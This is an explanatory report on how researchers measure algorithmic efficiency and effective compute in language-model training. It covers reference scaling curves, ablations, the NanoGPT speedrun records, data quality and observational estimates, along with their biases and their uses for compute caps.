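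Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can cut the FLOP needed to reach a given ability many times over, which gives the small model a high multiplier. But according to Epoch AI, a developer whose largest run used 10²⁵ FLOP can't use distillation to get beyond what 10²⁵ FLOP already gave it. A large multiplier at small scale is therefore little evidence of what the developer could do at the frontier. Effective compute is also undefined if the old method stops improving before it reaches the new model's loss, because no amount of compute would make it match.

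*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how AI researchers usually measure algorithm quality with how economists estimate productivity. Economists attribute to technology whatever growth the measured inputs don't explain. AI researchers likewise divide an index of capability by training compute and treat the result as the quality of the algorithms. The paper gives an extreme case in which this method fails. Suppose capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. If quality is 100 and compute is 10, doubling quality doesn't change capability, but doubling compute quadruples it. An analyst who divides capability by compute would then conclude that the algorithms had become twice as good, although they had not changed.

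The same paper suggests another reading of the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues, which is that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. If a cap stopped them from scaling, they might look for methods that help at a fixed scale, and past slopes would predict the later gains poorly. Nobody has tested this. Forecasters have mostly accepted the simplification of using one efficiency figure at every scale. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, multiplies FLOP by a single software efficiency figure and lists among its limitations that improvements may vary with the scale of computation.

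A forecaster can accept that, but a rule has to specify its reference. A frozen public method gives every developer the same curve, but developers' methods drift away from it over the years, and any difference in slope can then affect the result more. The alternative is to use the method behind the developer's previous model, which would be closer to the new one. Each company would then have its own private reference, and an auditor would need access to the old method and enough chips to train larger models with it. This version is nearest to Anthropic's 2024 definition. It would also make successive steps hard to add up, because the reference would change after every model.

 

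### Extrapolating the reference

On the Transformer curve from Gundlach and colleagues, the two models in the example sit at roughly 1 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The runs behind that curve used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so both readings lie about a million times beyond them. Larger reference runs would narrow the gap but could hardly close it, because matching a frontier model with the reference method takes more compute than the developer used. For a model with an efficiency multiplier of 12, training the reference to the same loss would take twelve times as much compute as training the model.

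Errors grow with the distance of the extrapolation. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that uncertainty about the exponent widens a forecast with the logarithm of the distance from the last run, and that uncertainty about the floor widens it further. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) examines how an error in one run's loss affects the prediction for a larger run, using a straight-line fit on logarithmic axes. With five runs spaced a factor of ten apart, a 1% error in the loss of the largest run shifts the predicted loss at a thousand times that size by 1.2%. At α = 0.093, that changes the FLOP reading by about 14%, which is tolerable. A wrong exponent has a much larger effect. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% either way, keeping the curve fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, their estimate of the total efficiency gain by 2023 ranged from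 485 to 35,860 times, around a central figure of 3,360.

The best evidence that extrapolation can work comes from Marin, an open project that trains language models. Marin trained a suite of models called Delphi with one fixed recipe and registered its forecast for the largest run in advance. According to the model card for Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss of a 10²³ FLOP run and took 300 times less compute than the run. For a model like the newer one in the example, a 0.2% error in loss would change the FLOP reading by about 12%.

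A different formula predicts the same runs far less accurately. *Meta Models* (2026) fitted several predictors to the 81 Delphi runs with up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and tested them on seven larger ones. Marin's own forecast of the loss was off by 0.018 on average, and a fit of the Chinchilla form by 0.149. At a reducible loss of 0.43 and an exponent of 0.093, the smaller error changes the FLOP reading by a factor of about 1.6, and the larger one by a factor of between 25 and 100, depending on its direction. These conversions are rough because Delphi has its own data and exponent. Part of the error would also cancel when measuring the step between two models, because a curve that is too high for the new model is probably too high for its predecessor.

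*Skaling* (2026) fitted several formulas to low-compute runs and used them to predict the loss of 112 high-compute ones. On the runs with a nearly optimal split, which are the ones a reference curve uses, the Chinchilla formula was off by about 3.5% on average, while a plain power law fitted along one fixed split was off by less than 0.8%. So a reference curve probably works best if its makers fix the split and fit the curve directly to runs with that split, instead of deriving it from a formula meant to cover every split.

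An auditor could also report effective compute as a range. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) finds the curve that fits a set of runs best, then searches all the curves that fit almost as well for the one with the highest prediction at a chosen scale. One of its test sets has 133 runs from Meta's work on Llama 3, each using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP. Searching for the lowest prediction as well would give the highest and lowest effective compute that the reference runs allow. This range would not account for a possible bend in the curve beyond the largest run.

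### Tokenizers and test text

Loss is an average per token, and tokenizers cut text into tokens of different lengths. Longer tokens are harder to predict. Suppose the new model in the example has a total loss of 2.33 and its developer switches to a tokenizer that puts 3% more text into each token. If the model predicts the text exactly as well as before, its loss per token rises to 2.40, the same as its predecessor's, and the measured step falls from 5.1 to 1.

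Dividing the loss by the number of bytes of text instead of tokens removes this problem, as long as the reference curve uses the same unit. The tokenizer also affects training efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding that an inefficient tokenizer can raise training costs by 68%, but they left tokenizers out of their main totals because perplexity depends on the tokenizer and few standardized comparisons exist.

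The choice of test text is harder to settle, because a model does better on text that resembles its training data. If the reference learned from web pages and the new model learned mostly from computer code, the measured step will be large on a test made of code and small or zero on a test made of web pages. Both results are correct for their own text. Each kind of text also has its own loss floor, and possibly its own exponent, so an auditor would need a separate curve for each and some way of weighting them. Anthropic addressed this by weighting a mix of datasets according to its judgement of which abilities are dangerous. Developers could also train towards a fixed public test, which would make the measured step less trustworthy.

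### Matching on a capability score

An auditor could instead put a capability score on the vertical axis and ask how many FLOP the reference would need to reach the new model's score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built a score for this kind of comparison in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and the Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach. They assume that a model's result on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. From 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, they estimated ability and difficulty on one scale, on which GPT-4's ability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

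They then assume that capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b. A better method raises b, and k is the number of points gained when FLOP grow by a factor of about 2.7. The step between two models is therefore e^(difference in score / k). Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because Meta used the same recipe for the different sizes within each generation. The estimates were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. If a new model scores 0.3 points above its predecessor, which is about half a year's progress at the frontier, the step is 4.5 with a k of 0.20 and 12 with a k of 0.12. This gap is wider than the one between the two exponents for loss, and each k was estimated from four models.

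The score has advantages over loss. It doesn't depend on the tokenizer, and outsiders can compute it for a model whose developer publishes no loss. It also reflects improvements from post-training and measures performance on tasks closer to the ones people worry about.

It also has weaknesses that loss does not. One number can't describe a model that is strong in one area and weak in another. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a software benchmark than expected from their scores. Several did worse than expected on a benchmark about recognizing places in images, while Gemini models did better. Results also depend on the prompt, the surrounding software and how much computation a model may use to answer. They depend on how benchmarks are divided too, because splitting one into two similar halves doubles its weight.

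Marin's *About Delphi* reports that models trained with less than about 10²¹ FLOP score near chance on its benchmarks, so the accuracy of small reference models is little use for this method. The probabilities these models give to correct answers still improve smoothly, so Marin uses FLOP to predict those probabilities, then predicts accuracy from them with a curve fitted to other developers' models. This makes small runs useful, but the second fitted curve adds errors of its own.

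Differences in slope remain a problem. If a new method changes k as well as b, the step again depends on the scale and the reference. Ho and colleagues wanted to test whether this happens, but they did not have enough models at different sizes.

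## Controlled experiments on algorithmic efficiency

Researchers can't easily tell from released models whether a gain depends on scale, because developers change methods, data and compute all at once. Researchers get a clearer answer by training small models themselves and changing one thing at a time.

In an ablation, researchers take a modern training recipe, swap one part for its older equivalent and measure how many times as many FLOP the altered recipe needs to reach the same loss. That ratio is the newer part's compute-equivalent gain. In a scaling experiment, they train both recipes at several sizes and compare the slopes of the two loss curves, which isn't possible with an ablation at a single size.

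### Ablations

Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about a thirtieth the size of the smallest GPT-2. For each variant, they tried at least three learning rates, which set how far training moves the parameters at each step. They compared the FLOP needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every variant reached.

| Part of the recipe | What it does | Change | Gain |
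|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | lets the network learn more than straight-line relationships | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Positional encoding | tells the model the order of the tokens | sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
| Place of normalization | keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | after each block to before it | 1.87 |
| Type of normalization | as above | LayerNorm to RMSNorm | 1.09 |
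| Optimizer | decides how to adjust the parameters | SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |
| Learning-rate schedule | changes the learning rate during training | three common schedules | under 1.05 |

No single change doubles efficiency, and multiplying the gains from separate changes overstates their combined effect. When the team reverted four parts of the recipe at once, the separate results predicted a gain of 3.55×, but the measured gain was 1.33×. For the full change from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in an otherwise modern car. The engine might run worse there than it did in a Model T because the parts don't fit each other, so a test that swaps only the engine overstates how much engines have improved.

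The exact shortfall is uncertain because the figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from fitted scaling curves, while individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9. A gain of 2.7 is not far below the predicted 3.55. Still, an auditor who tested a developer's improvements separately and multiplied the results could easily overstate the efficiency multiplier, by a factor of almost 3 in the LSTM case if the fitted curves are right. Comparing the complete old recipe with the complete new one is safer.

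Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found a much smaller shortfall, but the gains they measured changed with model size. They trained a GPT-2-style model at two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. They calculated the gain by dividing 50,000 by the number of steps an altered model needed to match the unaltered model's final loss.

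| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary positional encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to run the same calculation) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Sparse attention (each token looks at only some earlier ones) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (parts of the attention step share numbers) | 0.67 | 0.93 |

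Multiplying the three separate gains gives 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger one, close to the measured 3.48 and 1.80.

Sanderson and colleagues classify the first three changes as "compute-independent", meaning that they help at every scale. The changes helped at both sizes, but their combined gain fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size, so the label fits only loosely. The two attention methods are supposed to help when more compute is used. They went from harmful at the smaller size to roughly neutral at the larger, and neither gave a clear benefit at either size.

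These results are weak evidence for any particular number. A full-size model of this kind needs about 600,000 steps to finish learning, so the experiments cover only the early part of training. The results for the larger model also contradict each other. Sparse attention reached a lower loss than the unaltered model (3.418 against 3.542). Under the team's definition, that should mean a gain of at least 1, but the team reports 0.96.

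### Scaling experiments

To see whether efficiency gains grow with compute, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design and fitted curves to the best results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 to 29 times as the target loss fell. The 7.9 is the same measurement as in the ablations, where a total loss of 5.3 equals a reducible loss of 3.4 plus the floor of 1.9. Of the changes the team tested this way, only the switch from LSTM to Transformer clearly changed the scaling exponent. A Transformer with the four older parts had an exponent of 0.089, against 0.093 for the modern one. The team treats these as the same, but if the difference is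 real, the modern recipe's advantage would grow by about 11% with every tenfold increase in compute. Replacing the AdamW optimizer with the older SGD also left the exponent almost unchanged.

They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, and estimated how much more efficient methods had become since 2012:

- The switch from LSTMs to Transformers gives 352 times.
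- Dividing compute between model size and text by the Chinchilla law, instead of the 2020 scaling laws, gives 3.7 times.
- Everything else gives 2.6 times, mostly from mixture-of-experts designs, for which the team took a figure of 2 from other papers.

The gains multiply to about 3,360 times, so the team divides up the credit on a logarithmic scale. The architecture and Chinchilla changes together give about 1,300 times, which is 88% of the total on that scale. The switch to Transformers alone accounts for 72%. The architecture and Chinchilla gains both depend on the amount of compute, and at 10¹⁶ FLOP the total gain over the period could be as low as 20 times.

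Only part of this is experimental. The team calculated the Chinchilla gain from published formulas, assuming that developers had followed the 2020 advice before 2022. For many models, only the developer knows whether it did.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The 3,360 figure depends on two lines staying straight far beyond the experiments. The Epoch AI author, writing about an earlier version of the paper, notes that the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP and the others at about 10¹⁸, while the curves extended to 10²³. In the revised paper they extend to 1.3 × 10²², still four to five orders of magnitude past the experiments. He also points out that scale-dependence might itself depend on scale. A slope difference measured on tiny models could shrink or grow in models a thousand times larger.

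Gundlach and colleagues fixed the curve at 10¹⁶ FLOP and changed the gap between the exponents by 25%, which moved the total gain to between 485 and 35,860. When they made the same change without fixing the curve anywhere in the measured range, the total ran from 17 to 2.16 million. The second range is too wide, because the altered curves no longer match the losses of the models the team trained. In both tests, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

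The data give no particular reason to vary the gap by 25%. The statistical error in the LSTM exponent is only about 0.001, and a shift of that size would change the total by about 40%. Poor tuning is a bigger worry. When the team followed a respected 2017 recipe for LSTMs, which includes dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), a small LSTM got stuck at a loss of 6.5. Without dropout it reached 5.9. The team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, whereas the field has spent years learning to scale Transformers. Better settings for large LSTMs could narrow the gap in slope, which would lower the 3,360 figure.

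Other estimates agree reasonably well with the fitted curves over the first part of the extrapolation. At 2017 compute levels, the curves give the Transformer an advantage of about 77 times. *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives 60 for the same switch, and Sanderson and colleagues estimate 20 to 50 from the original Transformer experiments on translation. But those experiments used about 10¹⁹ FLOP, so they provide little evidence about the remaining three orders of magnitude.

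Later work on mixture-of-experts models suggests that scale matters even more than Gundlach's team claimed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers, one estimating a gain of 7 times at 10²² FLOP and the other 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both, the gain grows with compute, whereas Gundlach's team assumed a constant gain of 2 times. The two estimates conflict badly, since the larger one is for the smaller scale.

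Forethought also compares the total with what developers would have gained if compute had stayed constant. In an earlier version of the paper, the multiplier grows 21,400-fold when compute follows its historical growth, but only 155-fold when compute is held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers. Most of the apparent steady progress in algorithms may therefore have come from using Transformers with more and more compute.

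### The NanoGPT records

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that tests complete training recipes. Entrants train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss of 3.28 as fast as they can, using fixed text and eight Nvidia H100 chips. The starting time in 2024 was 45 minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record had fallen to 3 minutes by January 2025 and later fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counts 77 records by March 2026. The best time was then 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than at the start. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes a run of 81.2 seconds in May.

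A program can finish sooner without using fewer FLOP if it makes better use of the chips. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach, the first author of the MIT paper, used AI models to estimate the FLOP behind each record. He found that improvements that didn't save FLOP account for a factor of only about 1.1 of the speedup. The contest is therefore a fair record of training efficiency at one small size.

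The yearly rate depends heavily on the starting date. A 31-fold speedup in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year. Gundlach spreads the gain over the seven years since OpenAI released GPT-2, which gives about 1.6-fold a year, and he thinks this better represents progress at that scale. The contest began with a fairly plain recipe, and the early entrants mostly brought in what the field already knew. METR divides the speedup into factors of 6.7 from ideas imported unchanged, 3.0 from ideas that entrants adapted and 1.6 from ideas they invented. A developer that lags behind the published methods could likewise take a large step in effective compute without inventing anything.

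Some of these gains carry over to large models. The Muon optimizer came out of the contest, and the developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 have since used it at frontier scale. Other gains probably don't carry over, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale. Gundlach found similar gains in models of 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, with slightly larger gains in the smaller model.

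### How much compute the research itself needs

If better methods came only from large experiments, a cap on FLOP would also slow their discovery. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this on 36 pretraining innovations used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the FLOP of all the experiments in the paper that introduced it. Nine needed almost none, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Among the rest, the FLOP per innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

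About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to the FLOP used to train GPT-2, or under a cap of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If the trend continues, the typical innovation will need about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, so a cap at that level might start to constrain research.

His count leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work needed to show that an idea holds up at scale, so the research actually took more compute. But researchers short of chips would waste less compute. The count also weights all innovations equally, though their measured gains differ greatly. The clearest case is the Transformer, whose inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with less than a tenth of the computing capacity of a single H100. A cap on training runs would not have prevented that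 discovery, but it would have kept developers from getting most of its benefit.

### The share that comes from data

Each of these experiments compares methods on the same training text, so they all miss any gain from better text. Gundlach and colleagues left data out of their total because loss on one dataset is hard to compare with loss on another. They do report figures from DataComp-LM, a 2024 comparison of training datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. DataComp-LM claimed a tenfold efficiency gain for its own dataset, while most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other.

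Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data matters much more than this. His main example is Qwen3 (2025), which uses nearly the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 (2023) but performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to training text written or selected to teach the skills that benchmarks test. He also points out that two data-labelling companies each earn roughly $1 billion a year, mostly from AI developers. Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence, and he proposes running a 2022 training recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on 2022 data and on 2025 data, with the same compute, to see where the gain comes from.

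Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a similar experiment. They took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because the training text varied, they couldn't compare losses, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

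These two gains don't multiply either. Their product would be a 44-fold gain, but Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year from the 2019 pair to the 2025 pair, or about 15-fold over six years. That is only slightly more than the gain from data alone. They describe the two sources as mostly independent because adding a separate effect for each explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, but that doesn't mean the savings in compute multiply.

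The benchmarks also favour some datasets over others. The Pile, a mixture that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than a 2019 collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, probably because the benchmarks consist mainly of questions in ordinary web prose. Patel and Han acknowledge that the numbers would look very different on a coding test.

Gundlach puts the gain from better text at 2 to 4 times over a similar period. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, matched the score of the largest GPT-2 on one benchmark with less than a third of the training tokens. Part of that saving isn't due to better text, because OpenAI probably trained on a small dataset many times, while Karpathy trained on a large one once. Gundlach is more sympathetic to Millidge's view on specialised tests, such as advanced mathematics. The disagreement is partly about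 what to measure. Training on a thousand expert-written proofs would hardly change a model's loss on general web text, but it might improve its score on a mathematics benchmark.

Data gains may also shrink with scale. Patel and Han suspect that small models benefit most from careful data selection because they have little room to store anything else, whereas large models can learn from nearly everything. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. This claim applies to choosing among existing web pages. None of these experiments tested text written by paid experts or generated by other models, and Millidge expects much of the recent progress to come from such text.

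### What small experiments could contribute to a cap

An auditor who can run both of a developer's recipes at small sizes can measure cleanly how much a specific change helped, which no comparison of released models allows. But the gain measured at small sizes may not hold at the frontier. Suppose that in 2017 a rule had capped the step at 10 and an auditor had tested the new Transformer against LSTMs at around 10¹⁵ FLOP. The auditor would have measured a gain of about 8, so a developer using the same FLOP as before would have been judged within the cap. At the compute developers were then using, the gain estimated from the curves is about 77.

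Small tests can also understate a method's benefit, as they did for the normalization and positional encoding changes that Sanderson's team tested. A method can even look harmful in small tests and help only at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers may be discarding such methods, and an auditor who relied on small tests would miss them too.

Larger tests would help. Suppose the auditor's biggest runs used a hundredth of the frontier model's compute. For a change like the one from LSTMs to Transformers, the gain would grow about 6 times between that scale and the frontier, or between 3 and 12 times if the gap in slope were uncertain by 25%. For later refinements to the Transformer, it would grow only about 1.2 times if the measured slopes are accurate. An audit at that scale could therefore estimate the gains from typical improvements to an established design fairly well,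 but could still be badly wrong about a new design.

Forethought's conclusion is more encouraging for limits on the size of training runs, because if a cap on FLOP also holds back the gains that need scale, there is less need to restrict research as well. The same reasoning counts against plans that let compute grow while trying to hold algorithms fixed, because more compute makes better methods easier to notice.

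## Estimates of efficiency gains from released models

Released models include those at the frontier, far above the scale of controlled experiments, and their performance reflects better training text as well as better methods. However, researchers have to work out afterwards how much of each improvement came from extra FLOP.

Researchers estimate efficiency gains from released models in two ways. One method tracks the fewest FLOP that any model has needed to reach a fixed score. If one model reaches the score with 10²⁵ FLOP and another reaches it a year later with 5 × 10²³, the requirement has fallen 20-fold in a year. The other method fits an equation to data from many models, relating score to compute and release date. Any improvement in score associated with a later release date, at the same compute, counts as a gain in efficiency.

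### Fitting loss, compute and date

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers 2012 to 2023. The team collected more than 400 language models with published or newly measured results on three standard sets of text. For 231 of them it knew the loss, the publication date, the number of parameters and the amount of training text. It then adapted the Chinchilla scaling law:

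loss = E + A / (N × q_N)^α + B / (D × q_D)^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. q_N and q_D represent how well the methods available at the time use each of them, and each grows by its own fixed percentage every year. Because FLOP are proportional to N × D, the two gains multiply. If q_N grows by 50% a year and q_D doubles, effective compute triples with no change in FLOP.

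The team found that the FLOP needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months (90% interval 2 to 22 months), a gain of 2.8 times a year (1.5 to 64). The first version of the paper gave a much narrower interval of 5 to 14 months. The 8-month figure pools all the equations the team tried. Their preferred equation alone gives a halving time of 6.1 months (3.3 to 11.3), or a gain of about 4 times a year.

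Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, this pace compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold. That figure is an extrapolation, and the team found no gain of even 10,000-fold in its data. It also depends heavily on the pace. The nine-year gain is about 30-fold if the requirement halves every 22 months, and more than 10¹⁶-fold if it halves every 2 months.

The team tried about 90 variants of the equation. Those whose exponents change over time predicted held-out models about as well as the preferred one, so the data aren't enough to determine whether better methods only shift the loss curve or also steepen it. This matters for gains that depend on scale, such as the Transformer's. The first version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* assumes that Transformers lower the loss by the same percentage at every scale. It estimates their advantage over older designs at 7.2 times (3.3 to 45.7),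 and the figure barely changes with compute. Gundlach and colleagues, who trained both designs, found that the advantage grows with scale.

### Whitfill's objection

The equation also treats all developers as equally efficient on any given date, as if a university group in 2023 had methods as good as OpenAI's. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this can bias the result. The problem arises mainly when a developer's efficiency is related to how much compute it uses. The two can be related because a developer tests its methods in small experiments before deciding how large a model to train.

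The bias can go either way. If the companies with the best methods also have the most data, the equation attributes the effect of good methods to data and underestimates progress. If a company with better methods doesn't need to scale up, the equation underestimates the value of data and overestimates progress. In Whitfill's example, Anthropic can use modest data to release a better model than xAI's and has no reason to use more.

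Whitfill works out the size of the error for a simplified case with only the data term:

estimated rate = true rate − (true rate + g) × c / (v + c)

The rates are yearly growth in logarithms, and g is the yearly growth of dataset size on the same scale. v is the variance of dataset size around its trend, and c is the covariance of dataset size with the hidden quality of developers' methods. When c is zero, the estimate is correct. Whitfill ran simulations with the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true rate of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between dataset size and hidden quality produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%. He warns that the size of these errors depends on how much he assumed developers differ.

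Whitfill estimates, as a first pass, that the 2024 study may have overstated the rate of progress by a factor of nine. The study estimated the exponent β on data at about 0.04, whereas experiments that keep the method fixed give about 0.37. The rate of progress has β in its denominator, so if β is nine times too small, the rate is nine times too high. Whitfill says the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

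Dividing the logarithmic growth rate by nine lengthens the halving time from 8 months to 6 years and cuts the yearly gain from 2.8 times to about 1.12 times. The total gain from 2014 to 2023 would then fall from 22,000 times to about 3 times. That is hard to believe, because Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9 times from the switch to Transformers alone, on very small models.

The low β may also have a more innocent explanation. The 2024 study mostly left out the irreducible loss E because its data could not determine it, and a curve without this floor has a smaller exponent, like that of the 2020 scaling laws. If that is why β is low, the yearly term in the numerator shrinks too, and the estimated rate of progress hardly changes. The team reports that adding the floor back leaves its halving times about the same. Whitfill's general point still holds, but an error of the full factor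 of nine looks unlikely.

Anson Ho, who was first author of the 2024 study and wrote the Epoch AI post, agrees that the assumption of equal quality is clearly false and calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks progress is fast, but relies on the other estimates to show it.

Whitfill recommends using either experiments or an event that changes how much compute developers use without changing their methods, as an unexpected delay in chip deliveries might. No estimate in this section uses such an event.

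### Measuring the value of compute within one family

A partial remedy is to compare models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same recipe, so that differences between developers can't distort the estimated effect of compute. Ho and colleagues did this to estimate k, the number of points their capability score gains when FLOP grow by a factor of about 2.7. The average k over the three LLaMA families is 0.168. They then calculated b, the part of the score that compute doesn't explain, for each frontier model and found that b rose by 0.297 a year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the FLOP needed for a given capability fell about 6-fold a year.

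The uncertainty is large because the estimate depends heavily on k. With k from the original LLaMA family alone, the yearly gain is 5 times (95% interval 2 to 10). With k from LLaMA 2 it is 4 times (1 to 10), and with k from LLaMA 3.1 it is 20 times (7 to 50). The team is suspicious of the last figure but found no good reason to drop it, so its range for the yearly gain is 1 to 50 times.

Ho and colleagues also estimated k in two other ways. Fitting one line through all models with known FLOP gave a k of 0.22 and a yearly gain of 2.7 times (1.1 to 6.5). This gain is probably too low, because later models had better methods as well as more compute, and the line attributes all the improvement to compute. Fitting compute and release date together gave a gain of 20 times (7 to 40), which implies a k of about 0.12. Compute and release date rise together, so their effects are hard to separate with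 a regression, and the estimated gain depends heavily on how the improvement is divided between them.

The team also found that frontier capability rose by 0.352 points a year until about April 2024 and by 0.689 points a year afterwards. The change came a few months before the first reasoning models. With a k of 0.168, effective compute from all sources would have grown about 8 times a year before the change and about 60 times a year after it. The acceleration may not be real, because the team's method falsely detected one in 38% of simulations that had none. But if it is real, an average over several years would badly understate the recent pace.

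Training towards benchmarks could also inflate these figures. Ho's team compared scores on benchmarks that leading developers report with scores on benchmarks they don't. Scores were 0.12 points higher on average on the reported benchmarks. This difference could easily be due to chance, but at the average k it equals a factor of 2 in effective compute.

### The compute-slowdown estimate

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply the same idea to METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Their formula, with all growth rates in logarithms, is

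growth of algorithms = (growth of time horizon / slope) − growth of compute

The slope is the percentage by which the horizon grows when compute grows by 1% and the methods stay the same. Its estimated value is 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer. The resulting rate of algorithmic progress is 1.265 a year in natural log units (95% interval 0.667 to 3.614), which is a gain of about 3.5 times a year (1.9 to 37).

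A rough calculation shows where the figure comes from. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every 7 months, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. With a slope of 0.454, growth at that rate requires about 14 times as much effective compute each year. If raw compute grew 4 times a year, algorithms must have supplied the remaining factor of 3.4.

The figure is sensitive to the slope and the horizon's doubling time. A slope of 0.35 would raise the yearly gain to about 7 times. At the original slope, the gain would be about 24 times if the horizon doubled every 4 months, as METR's data suggest it may have since 2024.

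The slope comes from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the horizons of the Qwen models from their benchmark scores and measured the Llama models directly, but less carefully than METR usually does. They advise caution in applying the result to other models. The curve also seems to flatten for the largest models, even after correcting for Meta's use of the same amount of training text for every size of Llama 3.1. If the slope is lower at the frontier, algorithms have been improving faster than the estimate suggests. Both studies also rely on Llama 3.1, the family whose value of k Ho's team distrusts.

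The estimate is a by-product of the paper, which is about what happens if compute growth slows. The team assumes that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. Since the horizon and compute have both grown steadily, halving compute growth would then halve horizon growth. Under OpenAI's spending forecasts, a model that succeeds at month-long tasks 50% of the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

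If the assumption is right, a rule that slowed the growth of a company's total research compute would slow both factors of effective compute. A cap on the step would not, unless it also reduced spending on experiments. The assumption rules out AI researchers speeding up progress without more chips, and that possibility is one of the main reasons people want a cap.

### Tracking the least compute

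The highest estimates come from tracking the fewest FLOP used to reach each score. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), does this for models from 2023 to 2025. It uses FLOP from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For score levels five points apart, Scher listed the models that reached each level with fewer FLOP than any earlier model, then fitted a line through their FLOP and release dates.

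The yearly reductions in FLOP ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, depending on the score level, with a median of 16-fold. Scher's average, which gives more weight to the levels he trusted, was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. Removing the 45-point level, where the FLOP fell 30,000-fold a year, lowers this average to about 25-fold.

The first model at that level was Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far fewer FLOP, according to Epoch AI's estimates. That difference can't be a year's worth of algorithmic progress made in one week. In a similar example from the Epoch AI post, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the FLOP. A fivefold gain every month for a year would multiply efficiency by 5¹², or about 240 million.

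The method is also sensitive to errors in the FLOP estimates, because the model with the lowest count sets the record. A tenfold underestimate for one model can determine the whole trend, whereas an overestimated model usually doesn't set a record and so has no effect. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates of around 200× a year, until he found mistakes in the database entries for a few small models.

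A commenter on the post argued that the high figure came from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which used a lot of compute relative to their ability. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the average fell to 44 times and the median stayed at 16 times. The commenter withdrew the claim.

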